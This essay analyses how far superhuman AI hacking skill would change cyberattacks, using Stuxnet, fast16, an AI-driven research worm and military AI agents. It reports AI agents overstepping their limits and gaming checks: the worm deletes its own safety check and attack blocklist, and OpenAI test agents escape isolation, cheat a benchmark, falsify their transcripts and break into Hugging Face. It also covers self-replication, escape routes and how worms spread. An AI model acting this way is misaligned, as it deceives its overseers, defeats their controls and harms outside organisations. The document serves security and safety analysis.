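Engineers program industrial controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops, which in a sensitive plant may never connect to the internet. The controllers at Natanz came from the German company Siemens. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the oldest known version of Stuxnet spread only inside project files for Siemens's programming software, so an engineer had to open an infected file. The next version could copy itself, and Langner infers from this that by 2009 the attackers had lost their way of getting infected files to the right people.

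The new version travelled on USB sticks and across local networks. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, it used four zero-days, two for spreading and two for gaining more control over an infected computer. Some of its files carried digital signatures made with certificates stolen from the technology companies Realtek and JMicron, so that Windows would accept the files as legitimate software.

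Each copy of the worm kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec collected 3,280 samples and used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial infections at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. In one case somebody had put the same USB stick into three computers. Langner argues that the attackers went after contractors, whose security was much weaker than the plant's and who carried their laptops and USB sticks past the guards as part of their job.

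By September 29, 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. It could count only computers that contacted the attackers' servers, so the true number was higher. Langner thinks Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz when contractors took their infected laptops to other clients, some of whom had remote connections to offices on other continents. He says an engineer's laptop could not have caught the worm from an infected controller because of a programming error, as a popular story claims, since a controller held only the sabotage code and not the part that spread.

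Stuxnet left almost all of these computers unharmed. It looked for the Siemens software and tampered with a controller only if the attached equipment matched the arrangement at Natanz.

### Two attacks on the centrifuges

In most accounts, Stuxnet changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators recordings of normal operation. Langner found that these accounts combine two separate attacks made years apart.

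The first attack, already in circulation by November 2007, raised the gas pressure inside Iran's centrifuges. The centrifuges were an obsolete design that broke constantly, so Iran's engineers had built a protection system to keep the rest running when one failed. If a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbours, and other valves let out the excess gas pressure that this caused. Stuxnet took over the protection system so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out, which put more strain on the rotors. Before the attack, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the plant looked normal to both the operators and the alarm software.

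The second attack, which became famous, was about ten times simpler. It ran roughly once a month on the controllers that set the rotors' speed. One time it would raise the speed from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. The next time it would slow the rotors almost to a standstill and bring them back up, over 50 minutes. A rotor vibrates as it passes through certain speeds, and each pass could crack it.

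This second attack suspended the controller's normal program without replaying any data. Any screen that displayed rotor speed would have kept showing the last figure from before the attack, which would have looked right because rotor speed hardly ever changes. Langner adds that the staff should have been able to hear 164 centrifuges slowing down if they had taken off their ear protection.

In both cases the attackers held back. The pressure attack monitored the centrifuges and stopped before the gas solidified, which would have wrecked hundreds of them at once. The speed attack left the protection system on, although the worm already contained the code to interfere with it. Langner concludes that Stuxnet was a "low-yield weapon", meant to wear out the centrifuges early and make Iran's engineers doubt their own competence.

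The attackers also had no way to stop Stuxnet. It had no function for removing its code from a controller, and in August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the servers that the attackers used to monitor and update it. From then on it ran on its own, as it was built to do. Makers of malware can therefore lose control of it even if it has no intelligence. The loss of control mattered little here because Stuxnet could harm only one plant.

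### A delay of about two years

In January 2010 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency reviewed surveillance footage from Natanz and saw workers replacing centrifuges at "an incredible rate", in the words of a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *How Investigators Deciphered Stuxnet*. The usual estimate of about 1,000 lost centrifuges is often repeated but uncertain. *Stuxnet's Secret Twin* (Langner, 2013) calls the worm's effect on the nuclear programme unclear, since nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers it infected. Iran's centrifuges were also breaking before Stuxnet arrived.

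Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's programme back by two years. In the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage, more than enough to replace 1,000 broken ones. Because of these spares, he doubts that destroying every working centrifuge at once would have caused a longer delay. Pakistan lost about 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981 and still went on to build nuclear weapons.

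Stuxnet, the best-known physical cyberattack, took years to prepare and delayed one programme at one plant. The attackers were not trying to do as much damage as they could, so it is weak evidence of the most a cyberattack could do. It does show how much spare parts matter, since a saboteur has to keep breaking whatever the victim can quickly replace.

### What the attackers needed, and what AI could supply

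The skill premise is only about skill at attacking computers, and Stuxnet's makers needed more than that. They had zero-days, stolen certificates, detailed knowledge of the plant, equipment to test on, people who could enter the building, and several years. A far more skilled AI would help with some of these much more than with others.

An AI would help most with the zero-days, since AI models already find serious flaws in widely used software, as the PHP emergency of October 2026 showed. Two of Stuxnet's four were not secret. Other malware was using one in November 2008. A security magazine published details of the other in April 2009, about 17 months before Microsoft fixed it, so an AI could have learned of that flaw by reading the magazine.

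But the attackers could have done without the zero-days more easily than any other part. The 2007 version spread without them, and both versions used features that Siemens had included on purpose, rather than zero-days, to attack the controllers. Langner thinks the zero-days even led to the worm's discovery. Somebody submitted the 2007 version to a public malware-scanning service that year, but nobody recognised it for six years. The later version, full of rare exploits, behaved so strangely that a small Belarusian antivirus company noticed it in about a year. A more skilled attacker could avoid that mistake, but only by knowing when not to use an exploit.

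An AI could steal the signing key for a certificate from a computer on a network, but not from a device in a locked drawer. Symantec suspected that Stuxnet's keys were stolen in a physical burglary, because the two companies that owned them had offices close together. The earliest self-copying samples, from June 2009, had no signed files, so the certificates made the attack easier to hide but were not essential to it.

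Knowledge of the plant was much harder to get. Symantec believed that the attackers needed the control system's design documents, and that an insider or an earlier piece of malware might have stolen them. Symantec's *W32.Duqu* (2011) describes related spying malware that searched industrial companies for design documents that could help with a future attack. It contained no code for sabotaging controllers.

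Langner learned a lot about Natanz by going through television footage frame by frame, including the layout of the piping and how the centrifuges were grouped. A modern AI could do that in an afternoon. But he already had the attack code, so he knew what to look for, and he writes that its makers knew things about the plant that they could not have learned from its network traffic and computer settings alone. The knowledge also went out of date when Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which would have made the pressure attack useless. AI makes it easier to analyse documents and to steal them from networked computers, but it can't read a drawing that exists only on paper in a guarded building.

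Testing is the input that AI changes least. Langner is sure that the attackers built a working copy of a group of Iranian centrifuges and ran it with real uranium gas, because the same manipulations have completely different effects on empty machines. An AI might replace part of this testing with simulation, but somebody would still have to measure how real rotors fail to know whether the simulation was right.

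In a small 2026 experiment, the security company Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an existing attack from one model of industrial controller to another, both made by WAGO. *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the work was quick and cheap by the standards of such research, but that it left the controller permanently unusable. A laboratory can buy another controller, but the same failure in a plant would end an operation meant to sabotage it quietly for two years.

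The attack also needed people on site, even if they did not know they were helping. A skilled AI could more easily infect a contractor's laptop, over the internet or with a convincing email, but it would then have to wait for the contractor to visit the plant. Symantec found that the attackers' finished versions took between 12 hours and 28 days, and 19 days on average, to infect their first computer at a target organisation. The worm still had to get from there to Natanz. The attackers could not count on contacting it inside the plant, so its code had to contain everything it needed. An AI on a server elsewhere could not count on contacting it either.

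Finally, building and running Stuxnet took time. Symantec guessed that the later version alone took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. McDonald and colleagues date the start of development to November 2005 at the latest, and Stuxnet's makers finished the last known version in April 2010, almost four and a half years later. AI would greatly shorten the programming. It would also help with disguise, which Langner estimates accounted for well over half of the development cost. But an attack that runs once a month would still need months to wear out a rotor.

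Langner wrote that Stuxnet required the resources of a state for intelligence gathering, infiltration and, above all, testing. Hacking skill helps least in these areas. An AI could be the best hacker in the world and still be unable to repeat Stuxnet from a rented server. Governments that already have spies and test facilities would gain the most from such an AI, because it would do cheaply the hacking they still have to pay experts for.

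### An older program that falsified calculations

At least one sabotage program of the same kind predates Stuxnet. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), published in April, describes a program whose main parts date from 2005. Fountain (2026), in *Researchers find malware*, brought it to a wider public in June, reporting for NPR on a weapon that "twisted math", probably to slow down Iran's nuclear programme. Schneier (2026), in *Fast16 Malware*, thinks a state almost certainly built it, probably the United States.

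Fast16 sabotaged calculations rather than machinery. When certain engineering programs started, it changed a few of their instructions as the computer read them from disk, so that they produced wrong answers. Repeating a calculation on another computer might expose the error, but SentinelOne points out that fast16 copied itself across the local network, so the second computer would probably give the same wrong answer.

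Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the target programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The malware interfered only with full simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material reached a density that uranium reaches inside an imploding nuclear weapon. It then reported pressures that were too low.

The attackers kept this up for years. Fast16 had separate sets of rules for up to ten versions of the software, and the attackers seem to have added rules for an older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the scientists noticed something odd, went back to the version they trusted, and found that it soon went wrong too. Nobody knows whether the scientists worked out the cause, or how much time they lost.

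The break-in took little skill, since Fast16 spread with standard Windows functions and relied on weak or default passwords. Its builders also needed rare knowledge of how physicists simulate a nuclear explosion and of which software one particular group was using. A general AI model trained on the scientific literature might supply much of the knowledge about simulations, but identifying the software would still require spying on the group.

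Unlike Stuxnet, Fast16 could be tested on an ordinary computer with a copy of the target software, without any centrifuges or uranium. An AI could run such tests by itself, thousands of times if necessary. If falsified calculations can do serious harm, the lack of test equipment is much less of an obstacle. SentinelOne mentions the possibility of catastrophic damage, but people would have to believe a wrong number and build something with it, and engineers, prototypes and safety margins usually offer chances to catch the error or limit its effects before a bridge collapses.

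### The reconstruction of Stuxnet's code

In September 2026 an unknown researcher published a reconstruction of Stuxnet's source code, the human-readable text that programmers turn into a finished program. Until then, analysts had mostly worked from the finished program, which is much harder to read and modify. Tom's Hardware's *Researcher reverse-engineers infamous Stuxnet malware source code, publishes it on Github* reported that the code came with instructions for building it and testing it on an isolated copy of Windows XP or Windows 7.

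It is not clear how much of this was the work of AI. In *How the mighty have fallen*, an article for TechRadar, Amir (2026) asks whether it was a mix of AI and machine-made translations of the program that were already public. This is plausible, since AI is making routine the kind of reverse engineering that once took specialists months. In November the security company Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's Finder and a piece of malware from the hacking group Turla, as Zorz (2026) describes in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*. On a benchmark of such tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88% at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026).

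The reconstruction is less alarming than it sounds. The company that had issued the two stolen certificates revoked them in July 2010, and Microsoft began fixing the zero-days that August. The sabotage code fits only one plant, as it was more than 15 years ago. An enthusiast who just wanted to watch it work properly would still need the Siemens software and preferably the hardware, and Tom's Hardware doubts that many readers have industrial centrifuges.

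An attacker could reuse Stuxnet's general approach to controllers, which has been public since Langner and others described it. Langner warned in 2013 that this part would become outdated slowly because it exploits product features, not mistakes. Siemens took two years to fix one of the weaknesses in its engineering software, and others still had no fix when he wrote. Readable code makes the approach easier for both attackers and defenders to understand, but it doesn't include engineering drawings of any other plant.

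### What an indiscriminate version would gain and lose

Stuxnet did limited damage because it was precise. It reached computers in more than 155 countries but left nearly all of them unharmed. An attacker who didn't care about precision could skip most of the expensive steps, including studying one secret plant, building a copy of it and disguising the damage as bad luck.

Langner thought this was the real danger. Few people would try to repeat Stuxnet against a uranium plant in the United States, but power stations, substations and chemical plants are more numerous and easier to reach. They also use standard products from a handful of suppliers, so an attack designed for one can work on others. An attacker can then make up for an unreliable attack by using it on many targets. To use invented figures, if a tailored attack has a 90% chance of success against one plant and a crude one has a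 5% chance against each of 500, the crude attack would disrupt 25 plants on average. Langner notes that losing a single substation hardly affects a power grid, but losing many at once can bring down the rest.

Stuxnet had years to work because nobody knew it was there. A worm that stopped equipment everywhere would be front-page news within hours, and operators could disconnect their plants and switch to manual control where they still had it. The worm might also hit the attacker's own country, given how far Stuxnet spread by accident. But Langner argued that even after an attack was discovered, protecting similar plants could take more than a year, so the attacker might be able to strike again in the meantime.

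Symantec and Langner disagree about how much controller setups vary, which determines how well such an attack could scale. Symantec wrote that every controller is set up in its own way, so an attacker needs the plans. Langner wrote that modern plants have similar or even identical configurations. Both can be right, depending on the kind of damage. An attacker has to know about the turbine to make its controller destroy it, but knowing the controller's model may be enough to make the controller stop working. Forescout's ruined device was a failure as precise sabotage, but it might have satisfied an attacker who only wanted to shut things down.

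Superhuman hacking skill would therefore help most with an indiscriminate attack, which depends more on software flaws and less on spies. But lasting physical damage would also be hardest to achieve with this kind of attack. Stopped controllers can cause an outage, which is serious if it lasts, but engineers can replace or reprogram them. Broken turbines and transformers take far longer to replace, but breaking them on purpose requires much of the research that the attacker hoped to avoid.

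Langner believed that groups without state backing could already carry out a crude attack on many plants in 2013, and he admitted that he didn't know why nobody had. A better AI would remove the obstacle if these groups lacked the skill after all, but it would change less if they lacked the desire. Even then, it would reduce the number of people who have to agree to take part. Stuxnet needed at least five to ten willing programmers, whereas one might be enough with a sufficiently capable model.

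## Malware that runs its own AI model: a 2026 research worm and military cyber agents

Stuxnet's makers had to plan everything it would do inside Natanz in advance, but a worm that carried its own AI model could make those decisions during the attack. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a working prototype, built mainly at the University of Toronto. It uses an open-weight language model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The model analyzes each computer the worm reaches and devises an attack on it. When the worm takes over a computer with a powerful enough GPU, it can install another copy of the model there, so the infected computers supply the computing power for further attacks.

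The company that runs a commercial model can refuse a hacker's requests or close the account, but nobody can cut off access this way when the model runs on stolen computers.

### Fixed attacks and improvised ones

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 machines in 150 countries in 2017, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026). It relied on a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed months earlier. Such a worm stops spreading once enough owners install the fix.

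The Toronto worm can use an old software flaw on one machine, a default password on the next and a badly configured service on a third, so fixing any one weakness blocks only some of its attacks. It used no zero-days, and Guan and colleagues point out on their lab's website that most real attacks don't either.

The Toronto worm changes what the skill premise requires, because it uses many ordinary exploits instead of one extraordinary one. GovAI identified elite exploits as the main bottleneck for destructive worms. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers, but better security has since made this much harder, and states were behind the recent major attacks. The Toronto worm is slower than a worm with an elite exploit, because it has to query its model hundreds of times for each target, while the other can repeat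 the same attack as fast as the network allows.

The prototype consists of the model and a program around it that keeps it on task. Small models lose track of long tasks, repeat attacks that have already failed and can draw on few specialist techniques. The surrounding program divides an attack into stages, from finding machines to installing a copy, and gives the model only the notes it needs for the current stage. It also looks up published descriptions of known flaws. Copies of the worm share the passwords they steal and avoid attacking the same machine at the same time. Guan and colleagues withheld the model's name and much of the design so that criminals could not use the paper to build their own worm.

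The worm did not need its model to improve; the model's parameters stayed the same from the first machine to the last, and any new information came from reading. To test whether the worm could use such information, the researchers included three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could consult public write-ups of these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. In Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not on the team, says that the worm "can learn". Most of what it learns is passwords and notes on particular victims.

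The worm sometimes changed its own code, although nobody had told it to. It removed addresses from a list of machines it was not allowed to attack, and it deleted a safety check that had stopped some of its copies from starting. These edits removed restrictions on the worm but did not make its model any better at hacking, so they are far from recursive self-improvement.

### The test and its limits

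The researchers built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines for an imaginary company called FakeCorp. It had 25 Linux computers (five of which stood in for machines with GPUs), four Windows computers, and four small devices: a printer, a camera, a smart-home gateway and an industrial sensor. They planted at least one weakness in each machine, taken from lists of flaws and mistakes that attackers exploit in practice. Each of the 15 runs began with one copy of the worm on one machine, with no information about the rest of the network, and lasted seven days without human help.

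On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses in a network of 33 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 machines (70%) and installed working copies of itself on 20.4 (62%). It took about five days to reach half of the machines. Guan and colleagues report that it broke into 73.8% of them, which press reports rounded to nearly three-quarters, but that figure seems to be 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses identified.

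Only 44% of the worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake carrying it out, such as a syntax error. The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy with a different plan. All 15 attempts against one machine succeeded, but only 1 of 54 succeeded against another.

Persistence works best when nobody is watching, and FakeCorp had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection system. Every machine could reach every other, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case, and there were no well-secured machines to slow the worm down. The test therefore measured how well the model could attack weak machines within reach, not how far the worm would get in a real company.

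Goldman (2026), in *A new AI-powered computer worm could prove to be the stuff*, quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly, who has no doubt that AI-driven worms are a real and growing capability but thinks that monitoring and login barriers could change the results dramatically. Dan Lahav, head of the AI security company Irregular, told the New York Times, in the article that The Star republished, that AI systems are "unpredictable and clumsy" and do strange things that can set off defences. More than half of the Toronto worm's attempts failed, which would have given defenders many chances to notice it. However, its makers deliberately gave it no way to hide, and a criminal would add one.

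In the main runs, every copy of the worm also used a shared pool of GPUs instead of setting up its own model on the machines it captured, because the researchers had only 30 GPUs for all 15 runs. In a separate test, they gave the worm the passwords to machines with real GPUs, and it set up its own model in 22 of 32 attempts. No run in the paper therefore shows a copy breaking into a machine, installing the model there and using that model to attack the next machine.

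*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could break into a machine through a flaw in a web application, copy a model's parameters onto it and start the model there. The copy could then do the same to another machine. A small open-weight model running on one GPU succeeded in 33% of attempts, as did OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% when copying an open-weight model, compared with 6% for the earlier Opus 4. The agents attacked machines with flaws chosen for the experiment, so the results don't show how common suitable targets are.

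Progress toward AI that can copy itself has been quick. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues introduced RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that an AI would need to master to copy itself and survive. They found that five leading models posed no credible threat of doing so at the time, although the models could already do many of the tasks.

### When a worm grows and when it stalls

Whether a worm spreads widely depends on how many new hosts each infected host produces, a host being a machine that can run the model. Suppose each one tries 1,000 other machines, breaches 5% of them, and finds that 4% of the breached machines can run the model:

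new hosts per host = 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.04 = 2

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real AI worm. With two new hosts for each old one, the worm doubles every round, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024 hosts. If patching halves the breach rate to 2.5%, each host produces only one more:

1,000 × 0.025 × 0.04 = 1

The number of infected hosts then stays level on average, and a little bad luck can end the outbreak. If the breach rate falls to 2%, each infected host infects an average of 0.8 others, and an outbreak that starts with one host reaches a total of about five before it dies out.

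In the New York Times article that The Star republished, Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, says that only "a perfectly secure system" could defend against such a worm. That is roughly true for a company trying to keep it out altogether. Stopping its spread across many networks takes much less, because each infected host only has to infect fewer than one new host on average. But owners have to fix many different weaknesses to lower the breach rate, whereas a single patch was enough against WannaCry. They also have to do it quickly, and the PHP emergency of October 2026 showed how hard that can be.

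The hardware the model needs can change the result just as much as patching.

| Assumption | New hosts per host |
|---|---|
| The original example | 2 |
| Patching halves the breach rate | 1 |
| The model installs successfully on 69% of suitable machines | 1.4 |
| Both of these | 0.7 |
| Every breached machine can attack others, with unlimited borrowed computing power | 50 |

The 69% is the success rate from the Toronto team's separate GPU test. The last row accounts for the worm's ability to borrow computing power. A breached printer or laptop can't run the model, but it can send its queries to a captured machine that can. In the example, the 48 breached machines without a suitable GPU could then also attack others. If borrowed computing power were unlimited, the 4% would drop out of the calculation, and halving the breach rate would only reduce the number of new attackers from 50 to 25.

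Computing power is limited, though. The paper's counts for the individual machines add up to 996 attempts in a week across all 15 runs and 30 GPUs, or about 33 per GPU. At this rate, one GPU would need about 30 weeks for the 1,000 attempts in the example, although the GPUs may not have been busy all the time, and a real worm could skip unpromising machines after a quick look. For a worm this slow, the first number in the calculation is the number of machines a host can try before somebody finds it and shuts it down, so better detection would lower that number even if nobody patched anything.

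The model in the Toronto experiments needs a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre GPUs in four years, and that most of these have enough memory. But large numbers of them are concentrated in data centres, and an ordinary office may have none. In the test network, 5 of the 33 machines (15%) counted as GPU hosts, compared with 4% in the example.

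The requirement may not last. *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) describes Anthropic research in which a program split itself among 15 Android TV boxes, using a little of each one's computing power. Devices like these often go a long time without security updates. Anthropic thinks AI worms are "months away". If a capable model could run across such a group at a useful speed, far more than 4% of breached machines could help run it.

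Experts disagree about whether a worm could move a large AI model without being noticed. One expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argues that a system as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would need too much computing power to feasibly copy itself. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would also look suspicious. O'Reilly made a similar point to Goldman but warned that defenders would lose some of this advantage as models got smaller. The Toronto model is already small enough to weaken the objection, and the worm has to move it only to machines with GPUs.

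### Military AI cyber agents

Forum writers had imagined such malware years before anyone built it. A LessWrong post, written when programs could generate little more than code to reverse a string of letters, warned that malware might learn to attack by trial and error, with each infected computer helping to improve it. It predicted that the first big AI safety crisis would resemble a flu more than an uprising. Unlike that malware, the Toronto worm does not need to improve as it spreads. The Effective Altruism Forum post on "Hacker-AI" described a system that could find flaws, steal keys and passwords, hide from every detection method, and make itself impossible to remove. The Toronto worm can do the first two to some extent. Twice it also set up a copy to restart after someone stopped it, but the researchers easily removed these restart mechanisms.

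According to the Hacker-AI post, rival nations would want such a system. Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar of the Australian National University give the fullest version of that argument in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. A MAICA is an AI agent that plans and carries out military cyber operations without human help. Dubber and Lazar argue that researchers have overlooked the danger because those who worry about losing control of AI have mostly described a future superintelligence, while those who study military AI have mostly studied physical weapons. A robot tank that escapes its owners' control soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, which software doesn't need.

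In the paper's example, a government tells its agent to disrupt an election in another country. The agent researches the electoral commission, breaks into its network and learns from internal documents that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote. It wipes the digital rolls and their backups eight days before the vote, when the damage will be hardest to repair.

#### Why states would build them

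States can pressure a foreign government by threatening its country's electricity, fuel and water, and many already use cyber weapons to do this. Dubber and Lazar therefore expect states to design these agents to attack essential services. A criminal's worm, by contrast, might only lock files and demand a ransom.

They also think a state might want a "cyber dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed the government or cut the country off from the internet. This could appeal to smaller countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Countries would also fear falling behind each other, so they might deploy agents before testing them properly.

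This account of motives is plausible, but it is inferred from how states have used earlier cyber weapons. When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent. States also have reasons for restraint, since a weapon that chooses its own targets could hit an ally or start an unwanted war. Stuxnet's makers worked hard to limit its damage.

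#### How one could escape

A state could lose control of an agent after releasing it on purpose, or the agent could break out of the network where its developers were testing it. Dubber and Lazar think the decisive difference from physical weapons is that the agent can copy itself. Developers might build in this ability to make the agent harder to destroy, or the agent might start copying itself because more copies would help it complete its mission. Once copies were running in many countries, switching off one data centre would not stop the copies elsewhere.

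The agent might also divide one model among many machines and keep spare pieces elsewhere, so that the network could repair itself if defenders found some of the machines. Dubber and Lazar admit that sending data between distant machines would slow the model down and could make it easier to detect. They regard these as engineering problems that well-funded states could solve within a few years.

The Toronto experiments provide some evidence for this part of the argument. The worm edited its own safety check, which shows that an agent can disable a control it can reach. The outer barriers held because they ran on a separate layer that the worm could not change. In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm, and the worm spread unusually fast. After 80 hours they tried to stop every copy but missed one, which spread through the network a second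 time. They left this run out of their main results. If people can overlook a copy on a 33-machine network they built themselves, finding every copy on the internet would be very hard.

#### Which steps rest on evidence

The technical case is strongest for AI carrying out separate parts of an attack. Dubber and Lazar use the "Cyber Kill Chain", a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin that divides an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to causing the intended damage. For each stage, they cite AI tools that can do some of the work. Some examples come from real operations. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google confirmed that Russian, Chinese, Iranian and North Korean units were using language models to process stolen mailboxes and outline networks. Other examples are laboratory prototypes.

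The evidence was weaker for a single system that could do everything. Dubber and Lazar called the last stage, in which the agent decides for itself how to achieve its goal, the weakest link. They said a reliable planning system was possible but did not yet exist. A year later, the Toronto worm showed that one small model could find targets, break into them and spread. The worm's only goal was to spread, so it did not test the last stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents went further and broke into a real company.

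One objection is that autonomous agents are too fragile for real operations. Dubber and Lazar answer that computer networks are easier to understand than a battlefield, because the data on them follows published formats, and that even WannaCry spread around the world without being able to adapt. The Toronto results support both sides, since most individual attacks failed but the worm still took over most of the network. A spy agency that wants to stay hidden for months could not accept that many failures, but they might not matter if the goal is to cause as much disruption as possible.

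Dubber and Lazar also reply to the objection that large models are too conspicuous to copy. They list four incidents in which attackers moved hundreds of gigabytes of data without being detected in time, including the breach of the health insurer Anthem and a 2024 leak from AT&T. These cases show that large transfers can go unnoticed, but a spreading agent would have to avoid detection repeatedly. Their better argument is that the agent could install the full model on a few neglected machines and only a tiny program everywhere else, much as the Toronto worm borrows computing power.

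The least certain step is from escape to catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar call the risk catastrophic because the agent would target essential services and might be almost impossible to remove. They say that removing it could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. Their definition of a catastrophe, from Richard Posner, puts the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, near the bottom of the scale. But they do not estimate how long services would fail or how many people would die. An escaped agent might also do very little, as Stuxnet did on nearly every computer it reached. A cyber dead hand would be more dangerous, because it is built to attack without further orders and a false alarm could trigger it.

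Dubber and Lazar also support the order premise, predicting that people will "almost certainly" have to deal with these agents long before superintelligent AI threatens society. Joining existing tools together is easier than building a superintelligence. But recursive self-improvement could begin well before it produces a superintelligence, so a MAICA could arrive before superintelligence but after self-improvement has started. Dubber and Lazar base their optimism about planning systems partly on the increasing length of the tasks that AI can complete, and an AI that can handle long hacking operations can probably handle long research projects too.

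#### What Dubber and Lazar propose

They doubt that an international ban would work. Cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a country can't prove which ones it has without revealing the flaws they exploit, which would make the weapons useless. Software also spreads more easily than uranium. They think a ban would not stop the states and criminals most willing to take risks, and might make defenders complacent.

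Instead, they want states to keep these agents away from allied militias and criminal groups, and to avoid leaking the tools behind them. They also ask researchers to weigh the dangers before publishing models that can carry out whole attacks. The Toronto team did something similar by withholding details and planning to give only vetted researchers access to the worm. But anyone can download the model the worm used, and a skilled group could write its own version of the surrounding program.

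For defence, Dubber and Lazar propose software that detects unusual behaviour instead of looking for known malware, decoy machines that lure an agent so defenders can study it, and ways to feed it corrupted data. They also want power and water companies to keep manual controls and paper copies of critical records, so they can keep working if they no longer trust their computers.

Much of this is ordinary security advice that companies have neglected because of the cost. One of the oldest measures is to divide a network into sections and strictly limit traffic between them. In the spread example, a host that can reach only 400 machines instead of 1,000 produces 0.8 new hosts instead of 2, so the worm dies out even if no machines are patched.

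## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the forecast of an internet takeover

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it had tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then joined the attack. Unlike the Toronto team's FakeCorp, Hugging Face was a real company with live systems and people defending them.

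The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR worked on it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out while it works). Any statement about the agents' motives relies on the reasons given in those chains of thought.

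### How a test turned into an attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. METR estimates that the intended attack was impossible for 30% to 40% of the target programs.

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. While OpenAI was training an experimental model, one agent got stuck because somebody had left out a file it needed. It left a note in a shared storage system asking whether any other agent had the file. Other agents found the note and began to use the system as a message board. On July 4 their activity overloaded the system and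 caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, revoked the credentials the agents had obtained and fixed the flaw they had been using.

Four days later, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started a new message board after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately. More than 50 agents posted there within a few hours. Within four hours of work, the group had figured out how ExploitGym generates its flags, which let it cheat on every task in the test.

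The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected an automatic scorer to fail anyone who had obviously cheated, so they did not simply hand in the flags. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the full report, writes that they were mistaken. Agents that had already seen their flag counted as "poisoned", and the group spent days trying to make its cheating look legitimate. Some agents tried to replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones. Others tried to alter the records of their own work, and found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. More than 96 transcripts contain such false entries, although the entries the investigators saw were tests that a reader would easily notice.

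The group also tried to find out how the scorer worked. Agents set traps that would post information about it to the message board when an agent submitted an answer. They then recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs and set off the traps, at the risk of failing their tasks.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this research. One agent found credentials for the site and later uploaded a malicious dataset that made the site's server return unrelated files. Within hours, hundreds of agents were using the same method. The most common reason in their chains of thought was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. Some were looking for solutions to particular tasks, and others for credentials or computers the group could share.

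Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) stresses that these were separate agents with separate tasks, which set their own work aside and created their own hierarchy, though nobody had appointed a leader. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% took part, but most of the agents OpenAI was testing at the time never found the board.

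*The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that presents the data for general readers, counts at least 20 transcripts in which an agent asked itself whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three agents considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried. One agent called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. The agent that had uploaded the malicious dataset vetoed a plan to use social engineering (manipulating people into giving up access).

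### Five days at Hugging Face

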